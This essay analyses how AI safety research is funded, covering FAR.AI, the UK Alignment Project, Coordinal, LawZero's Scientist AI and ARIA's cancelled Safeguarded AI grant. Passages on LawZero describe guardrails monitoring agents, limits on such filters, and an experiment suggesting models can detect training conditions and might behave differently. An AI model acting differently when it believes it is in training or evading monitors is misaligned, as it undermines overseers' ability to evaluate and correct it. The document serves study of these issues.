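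Stan also points out that independent checks on AI companies increasingly depend on those companies' share prices. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects about $40 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth, near the bottom of Ransohoff's range. Groups like Redwood may receive some of this money, but the amount will rise and fall with the value of the companies they scrutinize.

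### FAR.AI and three years of funding

FAR.AI does technical safety research, runs workshops and operates a shared office in Berkeley. In 2023 Redwood's critics named it as a group that could use much more money than it was getting. In January 2026 FAR.AI announced that it had secured over $30 million from multiple funders during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical AI governance team, and support more than 20 fellows a year.

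The announcement lists five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Washington research centre CSET, and the AI Safety Fund, backed by an association of leading AI companies. FAR.AI argues that this variety will help it stay independent and survive changes in funding. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records one Coefficient Giving grant of $28,675,000 over three years, awarded in September 2025. If the total was only slightly above $30 million, that grant made up about 95% of it.

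FAR.AI's other funders would offer little protection if Coefficient Giving withdrew. Coefficient Giving's grant works out to about $9.6 million a year, and the remaining $1.3 million or so would cover less than two months at that rate. A second donor would make FAR.AI much safer only if it could pay for the core team for a year while the group looked for a new main funder. Smaller donors can still pay for work the main funder doesn't want to support, and their separate reviews may catch mistakes that one set of grantmakers would miss.

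The three-year term makes a bigger difference. FAR.AI says the money will let it offer competitive, long-term positions and build programmes that outlast "funding cycles". Someone who joined in January 2026 could expect about 32 months of pay from the main grant, compared with eight months for the researcher who joins the hypothetical one-year team in month four. An experienced engineer with an offer from an AI company might accept 32 months but would be unlikely to accept eight. A three-year term also lets a group start a fellowship programme, which would be hard to advertise if the group did not know whether it would exist the following year.

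The funding resembles an FRO's in size and length, but FAR.AI's brief is much wider. It works on deception, robustness to attack, and formal arguments that a system is safe, and it can move people between these as the field changes. It is therefore effectively a block-funded institute, and it became one through ordinary grants and a record that funders could inspect.

FAR.AI would run the same risk that Thomas described at Redwood if it doubled its research staff in a year. It is better placed than Redwood was because it had already published research and run events for three years, but fifteen experienced researchers would still have to absorb at least fifteen newcomers.

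The group also aims to make three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, about when the main grant ends. Nobody can schedule breakthroughs, so by late 2027 the staff may feel the same pressure to show impressive results that a team on annual grants feels every year. Coefficient Giving could reduce that pressure by deciding on a renewal a year early, based on the quality of the work so far rather than the promised results.

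### The Alignment Project's first 60 awards

UK AISI, the government body that had also funded some of Timaeus's work, runs the largest current programme of small alignment grants, the Alignment Project. It launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. The fund had grown to £27 million by the time UK AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about $36 million at 2026 exchange rates, nearly the same amount that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood in a single grant.

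More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied in the first round. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. It made 60 awards, so about one applicant in thirteen succeeded.

The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project and sometimes more. Grants usually start at £50,000, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a contribution of about £5.6 million to the fund. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor UK AISI's gives a length for the grants, but the amounts limit how long they can support a team. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, £50,000 pays for about three months of work. The full £1 million would fund the hypothetical team of six for under eleven months, or two people for more than two and a half years.

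Grants of this size suit people who already have a salary. Professors lead two of the three projects that UK AISI chose to describe. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the economics of incentives to controlling AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a way to make the results of training more predictable. Because their jobs don't depend on the grant, they can spend it on students, computing and time to try something in a new field. A few hundred thousand pounds is much less attractive to someone who would have to leave a job and start an organization to do the work.

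### What founders and grantmakers say about small grants

The usual argument for small grants is that nobody knows which ideas will work. OpenAI makes this argument for the Alignment Project, saying that the field needs many independent teams testing different assumptions because "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". OpenAI has an interest in this view, since a broad collection of outside projects does not compete with its own alignment team, but the history of the three groups gives it some support. In 2023, few funders could have said whether Timaeus's theory or Redwood's first project was more promising.

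In the forum discussion, one of Redwood's critics suggested that a funder could instead give 20 early-career researchers about $100,000 each for a year, with a monthly call for advice, and then expand or hire the ones who did well. This would cost about $2 million, less than a fifth of Redwood's 2022 grant, and a failed project would end without layoffs.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had written one of the two papers the critics admired, doubted that the plan would work. He thought there were few good researchers who could work productively with so little supervision, and few people to advise them. He also argued that money not spent on Redwood would have gone unspent, because funders lacked the time to evaluate more grants.

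Cotra's account supports this last point. She had recently taken over much of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking, and spent the end of 2022 working full-time on applications from groups that the FTX collapse had left short of money. Steinhardt had sent her a list of academics worth funding, and she thought she had been too slow to contact them. A $10 million grant takes more work to evaluate than a $100,000 one, but far less than a hundred times more. A funder with two or three grantmakers may therefore make a few large grants even when it would prefer many small ones.

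Applying also takes up applicants' time. If each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful teams in the Alignment Project's first round spent a week on its proposal (an invented figure), together they spent about fifteen years of working time. UK AISI limits this by asking only shortlisted teams for a full proposal, a sensible precaution that other funders could copy.

The angriest complaint about the system comes from Ronak, who co-founded Coordinal Research in 2025 to build software that would automate AI safety experiments. The company closed in early 2026. Ronak writes in a postmortem that it spent most of the first half of 2025 on grant applications and demonstrations and won no grants. It then raised $125,000 from investors. More than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, Ronak writes, and the rest covers two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months. Grant decisions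 took about six months, during which the funder made no contact and the founder spent about $5,000 a month of personal savings.

Ronak concludes that "small grants below the threshold of the work may be net-negative", because they keep a founder trying without paying for what the project needs. Small grants may also make founders hoard money. Ronak saved money in case it had to last until the next fundraising round, and ran the most convincing experiments only in the final months. Coordinal tripled its average score on a benchmark of AI research tasks in about a month, with about $30,000 of computing. Ronak wishes the company had done this six to ten months earlier, when the results might have persuaded a funder.

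In the postmortem, Ronak also blames the funders for favouring safe topics, describing non-profit AI safety as having "effectively one big funder" that rewards research credentials and bets that people in the field already agree on. The claim about one big funder is close to true, as Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of Redwood's grants up to mid-2023 and a similar share of FAR.AI's in 2025. Coefficient Giving turned down Coordinal's request for $1 million in April 2026, citing too little research experience.

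The second half is less certain. Timaeus was working from an unfashionable mathematical theory, and its first backers funded it anyway. One later supporter was openly sceptical of the approach. Manifund lets individuals make their own funding decisions, so an unusual idea needs to convince only one or two people. Safe choices are more likely later, when a group needs a million dollars and has to satisfy an institution, though Open Philanthropy did give Timaeus $1.6 million at that stage.

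Ronak also describes other causes of Coordinal's failure. Two co-founders left within a few months of each other, and the founder tried to be engineer, researcher and manager at once and showed the work to almost nobody. AI companies also built much of the product themselves, and Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool that lets an AI model write and run software, overtook an early version of Coordinal's system. With three years of guaranteed money, the team might well have spent two of them building something that everyone could soon get elsewhere. The investors spent only $125,000 to find out that the project wouldn't work.

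Even so, Ronak's point about a threshold explains why the same kind of money worked for one group and not for the other. Timaeus needed only its founders' time and modest computing, because it could test its idea on a model with three million parameters. Coordinal needed engineers, cloud infrastructure and a lot of computing before it had anything to show outsiders. Ronak thinks a founder needs at least six to twelve months without thinking about fundraising. For a team of two at the hypothetical rate, that would cost $250,000 to $500,000, two to four times what Coordinal raised.

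## LawZero: one alignment goal and a limited first runway

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, started with $30 million, 240 times what Coordinal raised, and put all of it into one approach to safe AI. It is the alignment group that most resembles an FRO, because it has a single technical goal, a full-time team and starting funds within the range FRO founders seek. But Bengio expected the money to last only about 18 months, until December 2026, and LawZero spent much of that time looking for more.

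### What Scientist AI would do

LawZero aims to build Scientist AI, a system that would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. AI companies train their models to please users, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches models to choose outputs for their consequences, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal from Bengio and colleagues, compares the system to a theoretical scientist who only forms hypotheses and uses them to judge answers. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI* that agency depends on intelligence, goals and ways to act. LawZero wants to increase intelligence and restrict the other two.

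The work starts with the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a format that separates verified facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people said. Suppose a company writes that its battery is safe. An ordinary language model learns that companies write such sentences. In LawZero's format, the only established fact is that the company wrote it, and the model also has to consider "the battery is safe" as one possible explanation for the statement. If verified reports of fires appear later, the model can explain both the statement and the fires by concluding that companies call their batteries safe whether or not they are.

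One component, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes of this kind, and another, the Predictor, gives them probabilities. The Predictor can answer a question *X* directly or by averaging over the possible causes *z*:

*P*(*X*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*z*) × *P*(*X* | *z*)

This is the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a predictor that violates it gives answers that depend on how someone breaks up the question.

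As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI agent is about to install a software update, and its operator asks the Predictor whether the update will delete customer records. The Predictor estimates a 10% chance that the update contains a faulty clean-up script. The chance of losing records is 60% with the script and 1% without it, which gives a weighted average of 6.9%. If the Predictor gives 2% when asked directly, an operator who blocks anything riskier than 5% would allow the update based on the direct answer but block it based on the weighted average.

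LawZero's training penalizes gaps like this. In theory, only the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would hold after taking in all the evidence, gets the lowest penalty. The Predictor also gets no feedback during training about the effects of its answers. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, such as predicting a bank run.

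### Which parts of the goal could have milestones

A funder could check the consistency of the Predictor's answers every few months. *Latent Coherence* describes a test in which a model infers a hidden fact from the evidence it is given, and the tester compares its direct answer with the average. An early milestone might be a small Predictor that does much better on this test than an ordinary model of the same size.

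Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the example, the model could become consistent by raising its direct answer to 6.9%, or by wrongly cutting the 60% to 11%. A second milestone would therefore have to test accuracy, preferably on questions where popular belief is mistaken, because those distinguish a model of the world from a model of what people say. Researchers could also plant facts in the training data, surround them with false claims and check which the Predictor assigns higher probabilities to.

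Nobody can check the answers to the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether a more capable AI system is hiding something, so LawZero can't set an accuracy milestone for them. It relies instead on a mathematical argument, given in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that a system trained this way would be honest on those questions too. The argument holds only under stated assumptions, including some about the training favouring causal explanations over imitation. Questions with checkable answers are mainly useful for testing whether those assumptions hold in a real model.

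### Three reasons it might not arrive in time

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training method that gives a system feedback based only on its behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect during training. This makes the uncheckable questions look harder, because a system that reports its beliefs and one that says whatever people would judge to be true can get identical feedback and then give different answers to questions people cannot judge.

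Bengio had already given a partial answer in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. He accepts that the Predictor may not reveal something it knows, but argues that people could trust it when it is confident, because the data format separates "this is true" from "somebody said this". He also argues that predictors with goals of their own make up a tiny fraction of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

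The argument about the data format is the better of the two because it directly addresses the confusion between honest answers and popular ones, and LawZero can test it. The argument about tiny fractions assumes that training picks a predictor more or less at random. But if LawZero starts from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people with goals, it starts close to the kind of system it wants to avoid.

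The second difficulty is with the guardrail, LawZero's first intended product, which would check an AI agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses results from computational complexity to argue that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful agent. Bengio seems to agree that a less powerful guardrail is not enough, since TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that it has to be at least as smart as the system it watches.

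A Predictor good enough to guard the agents of 2026 might be useless against those of 2029, so LawZero has to keep up with the largest AI companies for as long as they keep improving. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Bengio for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, critics argue that frontier models advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Bengio replies that the new training need not cost more than the usual kind, that LawZero can build the system in stages, and that it might turn out more capable as well as more honest. These claims can't be settled until somebody trains a large Scientist AI.

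Customers also want AI that acts, not just predicts. Bengio now believes LawZero can use the Predictor to build an agent with the same guarantees. That would make the work far more useful, but it is a much bigger goal than the one LawZero started with in 2025, when the point was to avoid building an agent. An FRO's board would probably have asked whether the team should finish the Predictor first.

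### What the first eighteen months produced

LawZero's main results so far are theoretical. Fornasiere and colleagues published their overview of the design in March 2026. The formal safety argument followed in June, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a new mathematical framework for building safe AI.

LawZero's research page also lists an experiment on existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often identify the sentence with perfect accuracy. Qwen3-32B could also tell random noise from dropout, a technique developers use during training, and did so better as the disturbance grew stronger. A model that notices dropout might work out that it is in training and behave differently.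 This is a useful warning for people who test AI systems, but the experiment used other developers' models and did not advance work on the Predictor.

The Predictor itself is at an earlier stage. When the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, LawZero (2026) said the resources would be essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale, so most of that work still lay ahead 13 months after the launch. Over the same period, LawZero grew from more than 15 researchers to about 40 people. The Lean FRO had produced more after its first year, but it started with a working product.

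LawZero's advisers and leaders include the chief scientist of UK AISI and the heads of METR and Transluce, two non-profits that examine AI models. These people are well placed to judge LawZero's progress and could do the job of the outside committees that Convergent sets up for its FROs.

### From $30 million to two governments

The initial funding came from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organizations, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Bengio gave the 18-month estimate to Axios in *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). He also told Axios he was not worried about finding more money, because investors now understood the risks and governments might also provide funding.

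He was right about governments. On 14 February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). LawZero was then starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff and had won a grant from the Gates Foundation.

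The two governments announced the money on 16 September, less than three months before the first runway was due to end. LawZero (2026) describes it as a commitment of up to C$300 million, a little over US$200 million. Fortin (2026) explains in *ALL IN 2026* that the money will pay for more scientists, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure, part of it in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

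Some press coverage says that LawZero has secured C$300 million, but that figure is a maximum, so staff can't plan on receiving all of it. How long the money lasts also depends on how quickly LawZero grows. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, wants about 100 staff within a year and well over 300 eventually. At the $350,000 per person of a typical FRO, the full amount would support 100 people for about six years or 300 for about two. Computing on the scale of the leading companies would shorten both periods.

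LawZero probably never came close to running out of money. An average of 28 people at $250,000 each per year would have cost about $10.5 million over the 18 months, so the $30 million should last beyond December unless computing has taken most of the rest. The bigger problem was distraction, because LawZero's leaders were publicly raising money for at least seven of the first 18 months, while the researchers were still writing their main paper. Ottawa signed its letter of intent before that paper appeared, so it was backing Bengio and a Canadian AI project more than a research result. A less famous founder with 18 months of funding would have had to show the result first.

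### How far LawZero fits the FRO model

| | FRO | LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Opening money | $20–50 million | $30 million |
| Staff | 10–30 | About 40 by July 2026, with plans for over 300 |
| First runway | Three to seven years | About 18 months |
| End | A stated date | Plans for continued growth |
| Product | A shared tool, dataset or method | A guardrail first, then perhaps a full AI model |
| Handover | To a foundation, a government or a company | Larger backers to pay for training at full scale |

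LawZero's opening sum fits the FRO model, but its runway was only as long as a long seed grant. Someone who joined in January 2026 could count on 11 months' pay, a third as many months as FAR.AI could offer then. LawZero's budget of $20 million a year was nearly three times a typical FRO's. With a smaller team, the same money could have given it four years to build and test a modest Predictor, though with much less computing power.

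LawZero meets the public-good test only in part. In its job advertisements, LawZero says people should develop AI as a global public good, and its non-profit status makes it easier to publish methods that competitors can use. But Patriquin describes staff developing products to sell, and Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development, imagines building the method into the systems of companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. If firms will pay for a good guardrail, the usual case for an FRO is weaker. Ramadori says LawZero would still celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought its product.

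Government funding is another complication, because LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The article also quotes Solomon saying the investment will help ensure that people build AI "on Canadian terms". Two governments can limit each other's influence, but a safety tool meant for rival countries and companies would be easier for them to trust if neither government had funded its developer.

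LawZero's handover plan is the weakest fit. Bengio, quoted by TRT World, says the aim is to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the biggest models. That is a plan to raise more money, and two governments committed before the demonstration. LawZero has no closing date, so nothing forces it to decide whether the approach has failed. A funder who finds a bet on one approach too risky could pay for a portfolio instead, as Resolution's $160 million grant does.

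Parts of Scientist AI would make good FRO goals on their own. For example, a large public dataset that separates verified facts from claims would take engineers several years to build, and would interest every AI company without making money for any of them. A team could measure it by its size, error rate and the number of outside groups training on it, and hand it to a foundation at the end. The dataset would be useful even if the Predictor never worked.

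## ARIA's cancelled £18 million grant for a new safety organization

While LawZero was getting started, Bengio was also scientific director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British research funder. ARIA planned to spend £18 million of the programme's money, about $24 million, on one non-profit that would do its machine-learning work for two years. It prepared the grant for more than a year, then cancelled it in autumn 2025 without choosing a winner, because AI companies' general-purpose models were improving faster than the programme's director had expected.

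### A limit on the chance of disaster

ARIA wanted to make AI safe enough for jobs such as running a power grid. Engineers would work with AI assistants to write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification, such as a limit on the chance that a power line overloads. A very capable AI system, confined to a secure facility because it was too dangerous to release, would then write software to control the grid and a proof that the software met the specification. A separate program would check the proof, and only the control software would leave the facility, so its users would not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

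No model of a real grid is exact, so the guarantee would be an upper limit on the probability of failure. For example, an operator might accept a one-in-10,000 chance of an overload from any single action (all the figures here are invented). If the controller proposes taking a line out of service for repairs, and the checker calculates that the chance of an overload is at most one in 50,000, the repair goes ahead. On a stormy day the calculated limit might be one in 2,000, so the checker would block the repair and hand over to a backup controller, which wastes more power but has a stronger guarantee.

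ARIA funded some teams to build the tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs, and others to try the approach in real industries. The £18 million organization would supply the AI. ARIA's April call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), explains that the organization would copy an existing frontier model and train the copies for four jobs: turning expert knowledge into mathematical models, reasoning consistently from them, checking that a plan is safe, and training controllers. The second job is close to what LawZero wants from its Predictor. ARIA said it didn't know which methods would work and encouraged applicants to list many, "knowing that you will want to drop most of them".

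### The terms

In August 2024, ARIA (2024) asked for expressions of interest from teams willing to do this work inside a single UK non-profit. The competition opened the following April with a paid first phase. ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. The teams could meet Bengio and the programme director, David Dalrymple, at least twice, and could spend some of the money on legal and accounting advice about setting up the non-profit. ARIA hoped to get better proposals this way and to reduce its risk on the large award. It warned that it might fund nobody.

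The main competition opened in June, and teams without first-phase funding could enter too. Under the June call, also titled ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the winner would work from early 2026 until the programme ended in December 2027. The winner would propose technical milestones, agree on them with ARIA at the start, and send short quarterly reports on progress and costs. Applicants also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million, though those promises could be conditional on ARIA's award.

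The total comes to at least £21.6 million, or about $29 million. At a typical FRO's $350,000 per person per year, it would have paid for about 40 people for two years. The budget was similar to an FRO's, but the term was shorter than the three to seven years that Marblestone and Gamick looked for.

ARIA allowed applicants up to 40 pages for questions on governance, money and security, and up to ten for the technical plan. It put more weight on the organization than on the science because an AI system able to design and verify control software could do a lot of harm if someone stole or misused it. Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit with its own board. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that the organization developed and released its technology in the interest of humanity. Applicants had to explain how they would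 make the non-profit status as permanent as possible, and how they would stop a spin-off or an exclusive licence from taking the inventions away.

Applicants also had to forecast how quickly their own goal might go out of date. For each of the four jobs, they had to choose a measure, test what existing tools could do, and predict how the score would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. Suppose existing tools can prove 30% of a set of safety properties, and a team predicts 80% by the end of 2027. If ordinary models would reach 50% by then without the team, the grant buys 30 percentage points. If they would reach 75%, it buys five. (These figures are invented too.)

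### The cancellation

Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA was due to tell applicants the result on 17 November. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple from 28 November, explains why nobody got the grant. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months, a run of four or five, had been more capable than he expected. METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete had also exceeded expectations. He now expected many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed worth much less than when the programme began.

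Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no one. The chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that ARIA could stop the competition so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

ARIA's interview with Dalrymple gives no date for these conversations. It also leaves out how many teams applied and what the first-phase teams did next, so it is hard to judge how much the cancellation hurt them. If five teams each used two people for the full three and a half months, they put almost three years of work into plans for an organization that was never created. ARIA paid for that work, but applicants outside the first phase wrote their 30 to 50 pages at their own expense. ARIA had also encouraged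 teams to collect letters from people who would join if they won, and those offers fell through along with the other funders' conditional promises. Still, stopping at once was kinder than interviewing people for a grant that Dalrymple did not expect to award.

ARIA kept the contracts it had signed. The teams building the tools saw no change to their contracts, funding or objectives. Teams with first-phase grants to develop industrial applications could finish their projects, but in early 2026 ARIA cancelled the larger second phase they might have moved on to. The £18 million had only been announced, and an announcement is the weakest of the four forms of commitment that the hypothetical team of six might receive.

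### How far AI had overtaken the goal

Dalrymple's evidence was somewhat indirect, since METR mostly tests models on software tasks and the organization would also have worked on modelling physical systems. He seems to have been right about proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for cybersecurity projects, cites a benchmark in which AI models had to write programs to meet 12,504 specifications and prove the programs correct. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, but on 27% of those in Lean. A year after the cancellation, Claude helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, according to the Lean community blog. A specialized model that a new team began training in early 2026 would have had trouble keeping up with that progress.

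It is less clear that ordinary AI progress would have supplied the other parts. Somebody still has to decide what a model of a power grid should include and what counts as safe. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan for the programme, Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will need to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully. The programme still funds tools for checking them. But it has put off most of its work on controllers for physical systems, and nobody has shown that general-purpose models can now design a grid controller with a guarantee.

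ARIA's assumptions about how companies would release AI had failed too. The original plan relied on gatekeepers that would keep dangerous models in secure facilities and let out only verified products. Ammann conceded in a May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on such gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also concedes on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress has disproved one of its assumptions, that companies might hold back dangerous AI from open release.

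That was a little too strong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A non-profit that had spent two years perfecting a secure facility might have finished with a good design that no AI company wanted to use.

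### From one organization to eight-week cycles

ARIA moved the £18 million to the teams building the tools. It had originally set aside £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*. Those grants last 27 or 30 months, longer than the cancelled grant would have, with a go/no-go decision after 12 months.

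Dalrymple justified the move by arguing that better AI makes the tools more useful. A proof checker's feedback is much harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case and tests cover only some. AI companies could therefore train their models on the open-source toolkit, and the improved models would use it more effectively.

The toolkit is also meant to suit AI agents better than existing proof software does. In Ammann's plan, many agents could work in parallel on separate copies of a shared store of programs, specifications and proofs. The store would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, without having to recheck everything already in it. Building the toolkit is a big engineering job with a public product, which makes it look much more like an FRO project than the cancelled organization did.

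ARIA then changed the applications. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall, proven to work correctly, that would protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In May 2026, after Dalrymple had become an adviser and Ammann had replaced him as director, ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity projects. It planned to give £2.5–3.5 million to each of three to six "blue teams", typically of two to four people, and to fund one "red team" to attack what they built.

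Verified software is still rare, according to the call, because proofs take so much work. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA hopes AI will greatly reduce this work. A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, so the red team's job is to find attacks that the specification missed.

Each blue team works in eight-week cycles. It builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and picks a new target, which ARIA has to approve. According to SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the cycles are there so that "ambition recalibrates continuously" as AI improves. A team working from September 2026 to the end of November 2027 would have time for about eight cycles. If AI made a target trivial,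 the team would lose at most eight weeks of work.

The team does not have to reapply for money when its goal changes each cycle, so a project can last up to 15 months with two-month targets. This is a sensible way to keep people employed in a fast-moving field, but it would be a poor way to fund work that takes a year to show results, such as a new theory of how to model continuous physical systems. ARIA funds that kind of theory separately, through the tools teams.

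### Could the organization have adapted?

Signing the grant would probably have wasted a lot of money. A new non-profit with a serious security operation would have spent much of 2026 hiring and setting up. Under the June call's timetable, other teams would finish the software tools in August or September 2027, so the organization would have had the finished versions for only the last three or four months of its grant. By stopping before it signed, ARIA lost at most the £1 million it had offered for the first phase, whereas it would have spent about £9 million if it had stopped a year into the contract.

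The objection is that a sensible organization would not have had to keep working on an obsolete goal. The Lean FRO rewrote its roadmap as AI improved, and ARIA expected the grantee to drop most of its initial ideas. A team that was ready to start in January 2026 could have begun on the verified firewall that Dalrymple had described in November. ARIA did not publish a new call until May, and the earliest projects were due to start in September. In November 2026, ARIA still promised on the programme's current page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". So cancelling the grant delayed the work by at least eight months.

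The comparison with Lean is too generous, though, because AI companies needed Lean more as their models got better but would have needed ARIA's specially trained models less. The Lean FRO also kept its mission when it changed its plans, whereas this organization would have had to give up its main purpose within months of opening. Its staff would have been experts in training AI models, and ARIA now wanted people who could specify and verify security software, so it was better to choose new teams.

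When ARIA cancelled the grant, it lost the organization that was due to take over the tools teams' code in 2027 and maintain it after the programme ended. Ammann's plan lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation and governance among the programme's open questions. Two or three engineers with five years of funding could do much of this work, and they would still be needed as AI improved because each new generation of models would bring new users. ARIA could have replaced the £18 million organization with a much smaller one funded for longer.

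The slow selection also contributed to the problem. ARIA asked for expressions of interest in August 2024 and planned to start the work about 17 months later. If it had funded a team by the end of 2024, the team could have spent 2025 on questions that general models could not yet answer, and ARIA could have decided what to do next in late 2025. In a field moving this fast, a funder that takes a year and a half to choose a grantee may find that its goal is out of date by then.

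Not every goal becomes obsolete in this way. Dalrymple expected AI companies to produce the abilities ARIA wanted, such as reasoning and writing proofs, because they sell those abilities. Bengio's case for LawZero is that honesty does not come with these abilities, and that ordinary training may even make models less honest. If he is right, better models make LawZero's work more urgent, although they also raise the standard its guardrail has to meet. An alignment funder should therefore ask whether companies will reach each goal as they improve their products. Companies will probably build a tool that finds proofs, but they are much less likely to build a test of whether a model is hiding its intentions, because they could sell the model without one.

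### The residency with Convergent Research

While the £18 million competition was running, ARIA was also trying out FROs. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) described the aim as launching at least one FRO in the UK. Convergent had never worked with a government funder to find gaps in the funder's fields and create organizations to fill them.

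Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* asked for projects costing £10–14 million over three to five years. *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026) reports that more than 90 proposals arrived within weeks. After interviews and a final day of pitches, five teams entered a residency from June to December 2025. Each participant could get £20,000 and spent about 20 hours a week learning to run an FRO, talking to likely users and writing a detailed plan.

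The residency was easier on unsuccessful founders than ARIA's first phase. Convergent designed it for people who already had full-time jobs, so a team that failed to win funding could go back to normal life with a finished plan. With two participants per team, the payments would have totalled £200,000, a fifth of what ARIA offered its five machine-learning teams.

One of the five teams worked on AI safety. ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation* describes that team's project as verifiable hardware for governing AI, which means building checks or limits into chips. The others wanted to map connections in the brain, make environmental data easier to use, breed heat-resistant algae for coral reefs, and improve ecological forecasting. All five presented their plans in London that December. Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* lists the AI team's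 topic as "Hardware for trustworthy AI".

ARIA chose two of the projects, and neither was about AI safety. Its *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) reports awards of £14 million to Meridial, which is building a microscope system to track connections between neurons in living animals, and £7 million to Echo Labs, which measures and forecasts the condition of ecosystems. The announcement gives no reason for not choosing the hardware team.

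| ARIA's commitment | Money | Length | How the goal can change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning organization | £18 million | Two years | New milestones agreed with ARIA | Cancelled before award |
| Tools software and interfaces | £14.2 million as first planned | 27 or 30 months | Go/no-go after 12 months | Running, with more money |
| Cybersecurity blue teams | £2.5–3.5 million each | 10–15 months | New target every eight weeks | Winners not announced |
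| Meridial and Echo Labs | £21 million in total | Three to five years in the call | Set by each FRO's plan | Launched April 2026 |

The two FROs together got more than the £18 million that ARIA had withdrawn five months earlier, so ARIA was still willing to make large grants to new organizations. AI progress is also much less likely to make the FROs' goals obsolete than those of the cancelled organization. Better models will help Meridial analyse its images, but they won't build the microscope.

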